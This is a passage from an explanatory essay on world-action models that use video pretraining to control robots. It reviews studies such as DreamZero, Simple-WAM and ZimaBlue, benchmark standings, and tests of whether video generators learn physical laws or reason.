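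These generators work by removing noise. During training, developers mix a real future *x* with random noise ε to get x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, where *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real future). The network learns to estimate x − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the real future, and the loss is its average squared error. A world-action model has one such loss for frames and another for commands. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, write the total as

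L = L_action + λ·L_video,

where λ sets how much the frames count. If a clip has no recorded actions, L_action drops out and L_video still trains the model. This is how footage of human hands can help a robot.

A vision-language-action model starts from a model pretrained on still images and text, and normally predicts only actions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences with two commands. Such a model can move a cola can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because its pretraining covered what she looks like and the robot data covered moving things, but it fails to untie a shoelace if the robot data contained no untying.

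Ye and colleagues also show how the joint prediction divides into two parts. In simplified form,

p(o′, a | o, c) = p(o′ | o, c) · p(a | o, o′),

where *o* stands for the frames so far, *o′* for the coming frames, *a* for the actions and *c* for the instruction. The factor p(a | o, o′) is an inverse dynamics model, like the labellers for games and screen recordings, except that the later frames are predictions. The factor p(o′ | o, c) decides what the robot will try to do. An instruction narrows this down, but the model still has to fill in everything the instruction leaves open from what usually followed such instructions in training.

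DreamZero, the model that Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, runs in a loop:

1. The model receives the camera frames of the last few seconds, the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints.
2. It starts with noise in place of the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 motor commands that go with them, then removes the noise from both over a few passes.
3. The robot carries out the commands while the model computes the next batch from the newest camera images.
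4. Real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the imagined video don't pile up.

Unlike an ordinary world model, DreamZero does not need a separate search through candidate actions, but it does need a lot of computing. At first, it took 5.7 seconds to work out 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, partly by training the model to produce clean commands while the video is still mostly noise. With a single pass, the model trained this way completed 74% of a table-clearing task, compared with 83% for the standard model with four passes.

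### DreamZero on tasks missing from its robot data

DreamZero has 14 billion parameters (adjustable values) and started from Wan2.1, an open video generator. Its robot data covers about 500 hours from 22 places, including homes, restaurants, shops and offices. The average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 subtasks, whereas robot datasets tend to repeat a few short tasks many times. The variety seems to matter. In a smaller experiment with easy pick-and-place tasks, a model trained on varied recordings got 50% of the way through the tasks on average, compared with 33% for one trained on the same number of hours of repetitive recordings.

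The main comparison was between DreamZero and two vision-language-action models, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Both had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data before training on the same 500 hours as DreamZero. Every test took place in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. On average, DreamZero made a little more than twice as much progress as the better of the other two models, with 62.2% against 27.4% on tasks that the 500 hours covered and 39.5% against 16.3% on ten tasks that they did not.

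The ten tasks not covered by the training data included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. DreamZero got 86% of the way through taking a hat off a mannequin and 59% through shaking hands. The rival models earned part of their score by reaching for an object and trying to grasp it, which they often did whatever the instruction was. Their smaller size is unlikely to be the reason, because when Ye and colleagues enlarged a vision-language-action model to DreamZero's size and gave it no earlier robot training, it made no progress even on easy pick-and-place tasks.

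On the scale of generalisation, this counts as a new task only relative to the robot data. Wan2.1, on which DreamZero is built, was trained on web video that very probably included people ironing and untying their shoes. Some of the tasks may also be closer to the training data than they sound, since Ye and colleagues count folding socks as new if the robot has only folded shirts.

Progress scores also overstate how often the robot finished a task. On another robot arm, DreamZero made 49% progress on uncovered tasks but completed nine of 40 attempts (22.5%). GR00T N1.6 completed five and π0.5 three. With so few attempts, chance can greatly affect the results. In a post on robot testing, NVIDIA calculates that a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%.

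The experiment most relevant to video pretraining used little footage. Ye and colleagues recorded nine of the uncovered tasks eight times each and gave DreamZero the video without any action data. Twelve minutes of video of people doing the tasks raised its progress from 38.3% to 54.3%, and twenty minutes of a different robot doing them raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are between 8 and 10 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it is remarkable that so little human video could help at all. The tasks were no longer entirely new to the model, because it had seen video of others performing them. Companies hope internet video will provide the same preparation for thousands of tasks at once.

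DreamZero also adapted to a new robot body after training on 30 minutes of data from it, and could then handle objects that were not in that data, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. Both robots have two arms with similar grippers, so the change of body was modest. No result in these tests reached the last level of the scale, where an agent builds a skill through its own exploration. DreamZero's memory covers 6.6 seconds, so it soon loses anything it might have learned from a failed attempt.

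When DreamZero failed, it had usually generated video of the wrong movement, which the robot then carried out accurately. Ye and colleagues find this encouraging, because better video generators should then make better robots. But if the model predicts a competent plan for the wrong goal, the robot will carry that out just as accurately.

### When the robot acts without imagining the future

Generating video is slow, so some developers have their models do it only during training. The models learn to predict both frames and actions, but at run time the action component uses only the current image. This barely lowers performance on familiar tasks, which suggested that predicting future frames was unnecessary after training.

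Zhou and colleagues tested this with three versions of a model on a two-armed robot. All of them started from the same 5-billion-parameter generator, Wan2.2, and trained on the same tasks. They differ in what the action component receives at run time:

- The "latent" version gets features computed from the current image, with no representation of the future.
- The "explicit" version gets features of the coming frames while the model gradually turns them from noise into clean video.
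- Simple-WAM, the version that Zhou and colleagues propose, puts pure noise where the coming frames would go, runs the video network over it once, and passes on the network's internal features. It never produces a picture.

Each version attempted each task 30 times, and the scores show the average percentage of sub-goals it achieved:

| Test | Latent | Explicit | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 87.6 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
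| Changed lighting, layout or background | 25.2 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200 | 37.2 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| New task, no data on it | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| New task, after video of it without actions | 10.0 | 68.9 | 87.8 |

The results in the first row would not have predicted those in the second. A developer who tested only under familiar conditions would have chosen the latent version for its speed, and it would then have failed when the lighting changed.

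All three versions had the same video pretraining, so pretraining alone cannot have produced the robustness. What the generator had learned about changing scenes affected the robot's movements only if the action component could read the features the generator uses to predict future video. Generating the video itself added very little. In a simulated test, a single pass over noise gave almost all the benefit, and the nine further passes that turn noise into clean video improved no score by more than 1.8 points. But when Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros, success on held-out tasks fell from 97% to 10%. They attribute the drop to the generator's pretraining, which used noise throughout and never zeros.

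Judging by its name, the held-out task, "Store in Order", was a new combination of parts of training tasks such as "Store the Blocks" and "Move in Order". Without any data on the combination, all three versions scored close to zero. Adding video of it without actions was enough to raise the scores of the two versions that use features of the future. Zhou and colleagues also held out whole groups of tasks in simulation, where such video raised Simple-WAM's score from 10% to 74% on one benchmark and from 6% to 45% on another.

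The near-zero scores without video seem to conflict with DreamZero's 40% on tasks missing from its robot data. The most likely reason for the difference is that DreamZero's robot data was more varied. Zhou and colleagues' robot had learned four tasks, while DreamZero's data covered a wide range of movements in 22 places and presumably included most of the movements the new tasks required. DreamZero's generator was also almost three times as large. Robot data makes some vision-language-action models more robust too. In simulated tests with changed surroundings, π0.5, which had extensive robot pretraining, scored 84%, and Simple-WAM, which had none, scored 80%.

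DreamZero's predicted video closely matches what the robot then does, so a person or a program could in principle inspect the next second and a half before the robot moves. Simple-WAM's fast design performs as well or better but produces nothing to inspect, which makes the robot's behaviour harder to foresee.

### Convincing videos that a robot cannot carry out

If failures come from the video, it should be possible to find out what is wrong with it. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, did this by separating the two factors. They trained an inverse dynamics model called AoE on 9,637 hours of robot recordings and then froze it. Next, they took tasks from a simulated benchmark, LIBERO, that neither AoE nor the video generators had trained on. AoE inferred actions from videos of these tasks, and a simulated robot executed them.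 Only the source of the videos changed:

| Source of the robot's actions | Success on held-out LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded actions | 72.3% |
| AoE, from the recorded video | 57.0% |
| AoE, from video by the generators Wan2.2 and Cosmos | 0.3% and 0.4% |
| The same, after the generators trained with an extra loss | 47.0% and 51.7% |

AoE could infer usable actions for unfamiliar tasks from real video, so the failures came from the generated videos. Even with 50 tries per task, the generators reached only about 5%. Their videos often looked plausible overall, with detailed backgrounds, but the gripper looked flat, its fingers took impossible positions, or objects appeared that were not in the scene. The ordinary video loss gives no extra weight to the gripper, although a centimetre's difference in its position can determine whether the robot picks up a cup.

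The extra loss corrects this imbalance by penalising errors around the gripper far more than errors in the wallpaper. During training, AoE infers an action from a generated frame. The loss penalises the generator when this action differs from the one AoE infers from the real frame, or from the recorded action.

Because AoE was used both to train the generators and to test them, they might have learned to draw frames that suit AoE in particular. Zhao and colleagues therefore also executed the videos with other inverse dynamics models. They also applied the same loss to complete world-action models, which produce their own actions at run time. LingBot-VA, one such model, improved from 35% to 47% in a test with changed surroundings. FastWAM, the latent design from Zhou and colleagues' comparison, improved from 52% to 56%. These gains are much smaller, but they don't depend on using AoE to infer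 actions from the videos.

The held-out tasks used the same simulator and type of robot as the training tasks, so they fall between a new combination and a new task. Even on these tasks, the generators relied on a model trained on a great deal of labelled robot data. When AoE had only 500 hours of such data, actions inferred from real video succeeded 1.7% of the time. In Minecraft, 100 hours had been enough to train a good labeller, but the game, controls and viewpoint never changed.

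Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, suspect another weakness in ordinary video pretraining. When a generator continues a clip of someone washing up, it can rely heavily on how that particular kitchen looks. The network they examined spread its attention over edges and background as well as the hands and dishes. They therefore paired clips of different people doing the same task in different places. The model receives one person's video and movements, plus a single frame from the other person's kitchen, and has to predict what the other person does. For this it can use the first person's way of washing up, but not the look of the first kitchen.

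After this training and some robot data, success on a benchmark where the robot follows a human demonstration rose from 40.9% to 68.3% with one generator, and from 59.8% to 77.7% with a newer one. The gains were largest on the benchmark's "unseen" levels. Park and colleagues also found that training on the pairs worked better than training on single human videos. The prediction task therefore matters as well as the amount of footage.

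### What more video adds

*ZimaBlue* provides the best evidence on amount. Its model first learns from first-person video of people and robots, then from recordings of many kinds of robot with actions, and finally from recordings of the robot it will control. *ZimaBlue* reports how often real robots succeeded at tasks absent from the training data as the data grew:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
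| The target robot only (300 hours) | 36.1% |
| Other robots as well (6,000 hours) | 46.1% |
| 60,000 hours of video as well | 66.9% |
| 120,000 hours of video as well | 77.8% |

Increasing video pretraining on this corpus from zero to 120,000 hours added about 32 points, and scores were still rising at that point. Because the aim and the target robot stayed the same, this comparison is far more informative than one between different companies' products.

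More video may help by teaching the model how objects behave, so that it can work out tasks nobody has shown it. Or it may help by making it more likely that someone in the footage does nearly what the test requires. Such near matches are hard to rule out in 120,000 hours of video, and they could matter a lot, since video of the same task took Zhou and colleagues' best model from 2% to 88%. The difference hardly matters to a company that wants robots to do housework, because people film plenty of it, but it matters a great deal for the idea of a general learner, which would also have to handle tasks nobody has filmed.

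Training on robot data can also work well if there is enough of it. *ZimaBlue* reports that its model ranks behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model trained on 100,000 hours of real robot data, on a simulated household benchmark.

Runway claims that policies improve as video grows, but the improvement it reports for Praxis-1 is small. The company measured how far from the target the robot finally placed an object, after fine-tuning. According to *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, the average error fell from about 18 to 16 centimetres as the pretraining video grew from 10 to 1,000 hours. The error therefore fell by about a tenth with a hundred times more video, and 16 centimetres is still too far off for a task such as putting a cup on a saucer.

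Runway found no meaningful difference between pretraining on web video (16.1 cm) and on video of remotely controlled robots (16.0 cm). If this holds up at larger scales, developers could do much of the pretraining without filming any robots. But *ZimaBlue* warns that the animation, visual effects and edited cuts in web video may weaken what a model learns about physical contact, so it uses first-person footage. Both could be right if web video is as good as robot video for learning where things go, but worse for learning how to handle them. Neither company has tested that directly.

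### Why the RoboLab standings don't isolate video

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tasks that NVIDIA uses to rank robot policies. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes it as a simulation based on picking things up and putting them elsewhere. Its tasks test whether a policy can handle new scenes and instructions that combine colours, positions and quantities, which mostly covers the first two levels of the scale. NVIDIA reports that the ranking agrees well with RoboArena's, which is based on real robots.

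In September 2026, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) introduced a world-action model that led the table at the time. It succeeded in 42.9% of attempts, followed among open models by Cosmos 3 Nano with 36.8%, π0.5 with 28.0% and DreamZero with 25.7%. Several systems have since overtaken it. A selection from NVIDIA's newer standings shows how little the order depends on the type of model:

| Policy | Type | Parameters | Success |
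|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | not listed | 86.0% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | not listed | 57.1% |
| BiMind v0.5 | Vision-language-action | 8 billion | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | World-action | 27 billion | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World-action | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | World-action | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| BiMind v0.1 | Vision-language-action | 7 billion | 33.3% |
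| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World-action | 14 billion | 25.7% |

By November, a vision-language-action model ranked above every model listed as world-action, although in September the table could be read as favoring video, with DreamZero as an early exception. BiMind gained 16 points between two versions of the same type, which is more than the gap between FLUX 3 Action and π0.5. DreamZero finished slightly behind π0.5 in this table, although it had clearly beaten π0.5 in its developers' own tests.

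The systems differ in size, robot data, fine-tuning and the generator or language model they started from, so nobody can tell how much of a difference is due to video. Some of the gaps are also small. If Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action were equally good, a gap as large as theirs would appear by chance about one time in ten with 1,200 attempts each. To isolate the effect of video pretraining, a developer would have to train two versions of the same model with the same robot data and the same amount of training, changing only the video.

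The standings don't measure how much work it takes to adapt a model, which may be where video helps most. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the model reached 80.0% in another simulated benchmark after fine-tuning on a Google robot that was missing from its earlier training. Google's original policy for that robot scores 52.4%. As in DreamZero's half-hour adaptation, the model was fine-tuned for a new body, but the original policy is a weak baseline because it is several years older.

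The language-model agents at the top are a bigger challenge to the case for video. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines the results of many robot benchmarks and finds the same pattern, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranking first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. Both control a robot by writing code. Playground suspects that their developers have fine-tuned them for robots, since they do much better than their coding ability would predict, but its data can't confirm this.

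So far, these agents are too slow and expensive for most physical work. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. World-action models react within a fraction of a second, so fast, continuous control is the strongest case for video, as it is in computer use. The two approaches also work well together. Black Forest Labs had a reasoning model plan while FLUX 3 Action moved the arm, and got up to 54% more successes per dollar.

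## Whether video models learn rules or match remembered cases

More video might help robots because the model learns how objects behave, or because the footage contains close matches to the situations the robot faces. When no similar clip exists, a model that has learned a rule can still apply it, whereas a model that matches the scene to remembered cases will continue it the way the closest case went, even if that case fits badly.

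Researchers mostly use simulated worlds to study whether video models learn rules or match remembered cases, because nobody knows everything that a large video collection contains. In a simulation, they choose every training clip and can calculate the correct continuation. These experiments test prediction, meaning whether the generated future matches what would really happen. People often confuse prediction with having useful representations, which are internal features that another network can use to work out facts such as an object's distance. They also confuse it with reasoning, which here means reaching an answer through several steps, such as finding a way through a maze. A video model can be good at one of these three abilities and poor at another, and an agent needs each for a different purpose.

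### A ball at an unfamiliar speed

Suppose a model has trained on videos of balls rolling at constant speed, and every ball was either slow (1.0 to 1.25 units) or fast (3.75 to 4.0). It now receives three frames of a new ball, which are enough to work out the speed, and has to continue the video. The rule is x_{t+1} = x_t + v·δ, where *x* is the ball's position, *v* its speed and δ the time between frames. A model that only matched cases would use the speed of the nearest training ball instead:

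| Speed in the given frames | Continuation by the rule | Continuation by the nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A model could pass a test at familiar speeds, as in the first row, either by learning the rule or by matching remembered cases. It could also pass the tests in the middle rows without the rule, by blending slow and fast examples. Only the test in the last row requires something like the rule.

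Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran almost this experiment in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. At speeds inside the gap, the generated balls' speeds drifted towards those of the slow or the fast group. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. When they trained it on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 and then showed it slower ones, it tended to speed them up. When the training set also contained mirror images of the videos, some slow balls turned round and rolled back, which no ball in training had done. Kang and colleagues think the model had taken a mirrored clip as the closest match.

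Their main study varied the number of training videos and the size of the model, and compared results on three kinds of test. For simple motions (rolling, colliding and thrown balls), they trained models of 22 to 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million simulated videos. Within the training range, more data and larger models steadily reduced the error. For rolling balls, the largest model ended with an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 produced by the measuring method alone. For speeds and sizes outside the range, its error was 0.427. Scale did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. As the data grew a hundredfold, a mid-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

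New combinations of familiar things were a different matter. In these scenes, four out of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, fell and hit each other, which gives 70 possible combinations. People judged whether videos of ten combinations left out of training looked physically wrong:

| Combinations in training | Videos judged abnormal |
|---|---|
| 6 | 67% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 60 | 10% |

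Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the total amount of data grew with the number of combinations. With 60 combinations, 24% of the videos a smaller model produced were still abnormal. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the number of clips, which agrees with what DreamZero's developers found for robot data.

Other experiments tested which features the model used to find a match. In one, every ball in training was red and every square was blue. Given frames of a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square. In all 1,400 test cases, it kept the colour and changed the shape to the one paired with that colour in training. Similar comparisons showed that the model gave colour the highest priority, followed by size, speed and shape. A developer would probably not have guessed this order, and it's awkward for a robot,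 because picking up a mug depends more on its shape than its colour.

These results come from fairly small models trained only on simple simulated scenes. They show that a model trained on prediction can make near-perfect predictions without learning the rule, even one as simple as constant speed. They can't show what happens after pretraining on internet video.

### Later tests of physical laws

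The best evidence that a video model can learn a physical law comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They fine-tuned six pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's. The training loss contained no physics terms. Before fine-tuning, none of the generators had produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

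A hanging lamp is a pendulum, and its motion without shaking or friction follows

θ″ = −ω² sin θ,

where θ is the angle, θ″ its acceleration and ω a constant that depends on the lamp. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and every swing takes the same time however wide it is. For wide swings, sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ, so the pull back towards the middle is weaker and the swing takes longer. The period grows roughly as 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the widest angle in radians. Between 10 and 60 degrees, it lengthens by 7.1%.

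The training videos gave the models little chance to learn this. The lamps always started at rest and mostly made small swings, and the effect accounted for only 0.74% of their squared displacement. Li and colleagues then released lamps from angles of up to 60 degrees without an earthquake. Given two seconds of earlier motion, five of the six models produced periods closer to the true ones than to a constant period, at every range of angles. This test is fairly lenient, but a model that replayed typical training swings would have failed it.

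The models also responded to changes in the cause. In 63 tests, the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a video. Wan, the most accurate model, followed the change correctly in 60 of them, although no earthquake in the training data had been edited this way.

Yet a model that has learned a law doesn't always apply it. When Hunyuan, another of the six, received a single picture of a lamp held out at 60 degrees, the lamp didn't move. When it received two seconds of a real swing ending in exactly the same position, the lamp swung properly. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish the law a model has learned from its estimate of the current state. Plausibly, a single opening frame in training always showed a lamp at rest, so the model treated this one as at rest too. If so, the model was matching cases when it estimated the state and following a rule when it continued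 the motion. From a single frame, only Wan got the lengthening right, and only in three of four runs.

Several differences in method could explain why Li and colleagues' results differ from Kang and colleagues' results with rolling balls. Li and colleagues started from generators pretrained on large amounts of video, trained them on one narrow kind of scene, and gave them the force that drives the motion. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered.

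Generators without such fine-tuning do much worse when a user asks for particular physics. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three openly available generators for different values of a physical quantity, then measured the value in the resulting videos. When CogVideoX was asked for a thrown object under weaker or stronger gravity, the measured gravity hardly changed. It depended instead on the random seed, which sets the noise that generation starts from, and each seed gave its own consistent but wrong gravity. DynamiCrafter showed a similar pattern with bouncing balls, whose bounces were almost perfectly elastic whatever the request. However, only a quarter of its clips in the normal range showed measurable motion.

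Neither a learned rule nor matching to the nearest case explains this, since either would make the result depend on the request. The test scenes were plain drawings, unlike most internet video, and the generators were small enough to run on one processor, so newer models may do better. But the finding matters for planning, because an agent that generates one future for each possible action could choose an action merely because its seed happened to produce favorable gravity.

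Video models also do worse when several physical laws apply in turn, as when a falling object lands and then pushes something else. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical prediction, reports lower scores on these scenes than on scenes governed by one law, because the models fail to carry position or speed over from one event to the next. Scores fell on real footage too, where the laws are the same but the objects are harder to follow.

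Some researchers expect to need a different design. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) argues that outside its training data, a network extrapolates according to the biases of its architecture, whatever the data contained. It presents a video world model that is, to its authors' knowledge, the first to extrapolate learned dynamics beyond the training distribution. *World Models* (2026), a survey, leaves open whether passively recorded video can be enough or whether a model must also act and observe the results.

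When an agent plans by predicting, its predictions look equally convincing inside and outside the range where they are reliable. The agent therefore needs a way to detect when its training data contained no similar case, or to test a prediction with little effort before relying on it.

### Useful features behind wrong predictions

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a separate component can read a clear signal of whether a scene is physically plausible from a video generator's internal states, even when the generator's videos break the same physical laws. Generated videos may therefore understate what the models learn in pretraining, and a robot policy that uses the generator's features, as Simple-WAM does, need not inherit all of its errors.

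Google DeepMind's GenCeption relies on features in this way. It adapts the video generator Wan2.1 for perception (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*). The network takes a clean, existing video and learns to output the answer as another video in a single pass, rather than by removing noise over 50 steps. In a depth map, for example, the brightness of each point encodes its distance from the camera. A text instruction selects the task, so the same network can also outline objects or estimate which way surfaces face.

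Wang and colleagues tested whether the generator was a better starting point than other pretrained video networks. V-JEPA learns to predict abstract features of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE V2 learns to fill in the hidden parts themselves. All of them received the same fine-tuning on 7,500 synthetic videos of people, then estimated depth in other scenes:

| Pretrained network | Parameters | Average relative error in depth |
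|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 28.1% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 15.4% |
| Wan2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 12.2% |
| Wan2.1, large | 14 billion | 9.3% |

The small Wan2.1 is only slightly larger than VideoMAE V2, so size probably explains little of the difference between them. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Wan2.1's training to generate video. But the networks also differ in their pretraining data and design, and this comparison can't separate those influences. Pretraining of some kind was clearly essential, because the same network learned almost nothing from the fine-tuning data when it started from random values.

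With a few more synthetic datasets, the large version's error fell to 7.1%. VGGT-Ω, a specialised system, reached 6.7% after training on about three million videos, while GenCeption used 8,080. The paper's claim of needing 7 to 500 times less data refers to such comparisons and doesn't count the enormous collection of video on which Wan2.1 had already trained. A developer who can download Wan2.1 still needs far less additional data.

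GenCeption was fine-tuned on synthetic videos of people, usually one at a time, but it could also handle real footage of groups, animals and robots. As with DreamZero's tasks, these were new only relative to the fine-tuning data, since Wan2.1's pretraining videos presumably included plenty of animals.

The pretraining may not have to be on video. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports that Vision Banana, a fine-tuned generator of still images, also matches or beats specialised systems on a range of visual tasks. Still images may be enough for much of perception, although they contain no movement to learn from.

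Wang and colleagues go further, calling their results strong evidence of a universal "world model" inside video generators. An article in The Decoder, *Google Deepmind argues video generators already contain the world models ...*, points out that GenCeption never asks Wan2.1 to predict what will happen. The article also cites a Tsinghua University benchmark on which leading generators, including Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, repeatedly produced convincing-looking videos that failed tests of basic physics and logic. Good depth maps are evidence that the features describe the present scene well. An agent needs such a description to find a door handle, but it also has to know what will happen when it pulls the handle.

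### Video pretraining against language pretraining

If video teaches a model about space and change, it should help with puzzles made of grids and shapes. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing CogVideoX1.5, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, with Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion. The researchers froze both models and trained only small added components, called adapters, on the same examples. The video model received each puzzle as a picture, while the language model received the same grid as JSON text.

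The researchers turned each puzzle into a short video clip that showed the question for the first half and the answer for the second half. The video model had to continue the clip from the question. It did not draw the solution step by step.

On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two to five examples, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8.00%, with two attempts each. Larger language models were already ahead of both, with OpenAI's o1-preview solving 21% in a single attempt. The comparison tests what each kind of pretraining contributes at a given size, not which kind of system is best.

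The differences in how much training data the models needed were larger. In one task, the model had to connect two points on a grid. These are the shares of cases in which it drew an unbroken path:

| Training examples | Video model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 20.5% |
| 300 | 94% | 53% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 79.5% |

The video model did better with 100 examples than the language model did with 3,000. It also adapted faster when the models were trained on 13-by-13 mazes and tested on 21-by-21 ones. It outperformed the language model at Sudoku, at a similar number puzzle called Hitori, and at Connect 4. In cellular automata, where each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours, it needed far fewer examples on two-dimensional grids, but neither model had a consistent advantage on one-dimensional ones. The language model was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably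 because so much has been written about chess.

The comparison matched the adapters and examples but not the format of the puzzles, which the video model received as pictures and the other model as text. A cell touches the one below it in a picture, but in text a row of other cells comes between them. Some of the video model's advantage may therefore come from the picture format rather than from video pretraining. Testing a network without video pretraining on the same pictures would help to separate the two effects.

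These tests measure how quickly a model learns a skill from correct answers, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a score on a familiar task. The results suggest that agents built on video models could need less training for spatial work. But the researchers supplied the examples in every case, so the model did not have to learn anything by trial and error.

### Puzzles that a generator solves by making video

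In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on 62 kinds of task without training it further. They gave it a picture and an instruction, then checked whether the video it generated solved the task. At least some of the time, Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds, simulate tool use, complete symmetrical patterns and move a mouse through a maze. The researchers compare the sequence of frames to the steps a language model writes out, and call it a "chain of frames".

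Veo 3 found a valid route through 78% of five-by-five mazes when it had ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written out as text but worse on nine-by-nine mazes. So drawing the solution has advantages over describing it for some problems.

Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about reasoning. Wiedemer and colleagues counted even one success in 12 attempts as a sign that the model has an ability, which is a lenient standard. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In the symmetry task, the best and worst instructions differed by 40 points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns. Finally, a language model rewrites the user's instruction before Veo 3 starts, and that language model may have solved some of the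 puzzles. Wiedemer and colleagues think this is likely for Sudoku. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the answer from the picture. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for physics, where an apple may fall only because the prompt described it falling.

One small result seems to come from remembered cases. Veo 3 separated objects from their background more accurately when the instruction asked for a green background instead of a white one. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest this is because so much video uses green screens.

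Much of the same team later tested whether newer generators can learn from examples in the prompt. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) invented a way of scrambling colours that was unlikely to be in any training data. The instruction stated the full rule, including which colour channel to swap and which to invert. With the instruction alone, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged. Adding one worked example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and four examples reduced it further in 28 of them.

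A model that could apply stated rules would not have needed the example. Showing the model only a scrambled picture helped almost as much as showing it the picture before and after scrambling. The scrambled picture doesn't show how the original was changed, so much of the improvement probably came from showing the model what the output should look like. Hochlehnert and colleagues distinguish this from learning a new rule, and note that the two can't be told apart by falling error rates alone.

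Examples also helped with perception, such as marking a person's joints, but less consistently with reasoning. On a set of 50 visual reasoning tasks, five examples made a difference small enough that it could have been chance. In some tasks, adding more examples eventually made the results worse because the models mixed elements of different examples. But Gemini Omni 1.1 got steadily better at invented cellular automata with more examples, which is harder to explain by appearance alone.

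Both studies found that more attempts raise the chance that at least one is right, but this only helps an agent that can recognise the right one. A program can easily check whether a path crosses a wall in a drawn maze. Checking a video of a robot lifting a full pan off the stove is harder, because it requires predicting how the pan would really move, and these models still get that kind of prediction wrong.

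## Learning new skills after pretraining

A video model can only predict how a full pan will move when a robot lifts it, whereas an agent can lift the pan slightly and find out. A general learner would constantly try things out like this in an unfamiliar environment. Apart from VPT's training with rewards, the experiments described so far didn't require this, because people supplied the demonstrations, videos or worked examples.

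### What copying misses

Suppose a policy learns from thousands of videos of people switching on the light in their own kitchens. These people have already learned where the switch is, so the videos contain almost no searching for the policy to copy. The policy learns that switches are usually beside the door. If a kitchen's switch is inside a cupboard, the policy will still reach beside the door, and it may keep reaching there if it has no memory of having tried. Lumine's repeated jumps at gaps it could not cross look like an error of this kind.

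Some footage shows people exploring, such as a recording of someone's first hours with a new game. A policy could learn from this footage how people investigate, but only if its memory includes the earlier attempts. FDM-1's memory of an hour and 40 minutes would be long enough, while NitroGen's single frame and Lumine's four seconds are too short. FDM-1's published results include no test of whether it gets better at an unfamiliar program while using it.

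Exploring also achieves little unless the agent can keep what it finds. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, complain that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", because engineers have to collect new data and retrain them before they can learn anything new. An agent can store a discovery in its weights (the values that training adjusts) or in its context (the record of frames, actions and notes it takes in at each step). Changes to the weights last, but they usually take a great many attempts. The agent can use information in its context immediately, but loses it when the session ends unless it saves notes.

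### Rewards with and without video

After pretraining on video, VPT's agent learned to make diamond pickaxes by practising with rewards, but learning was still extremely slow. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) puts the practice at 194,000 hours of play, or about 22 years.

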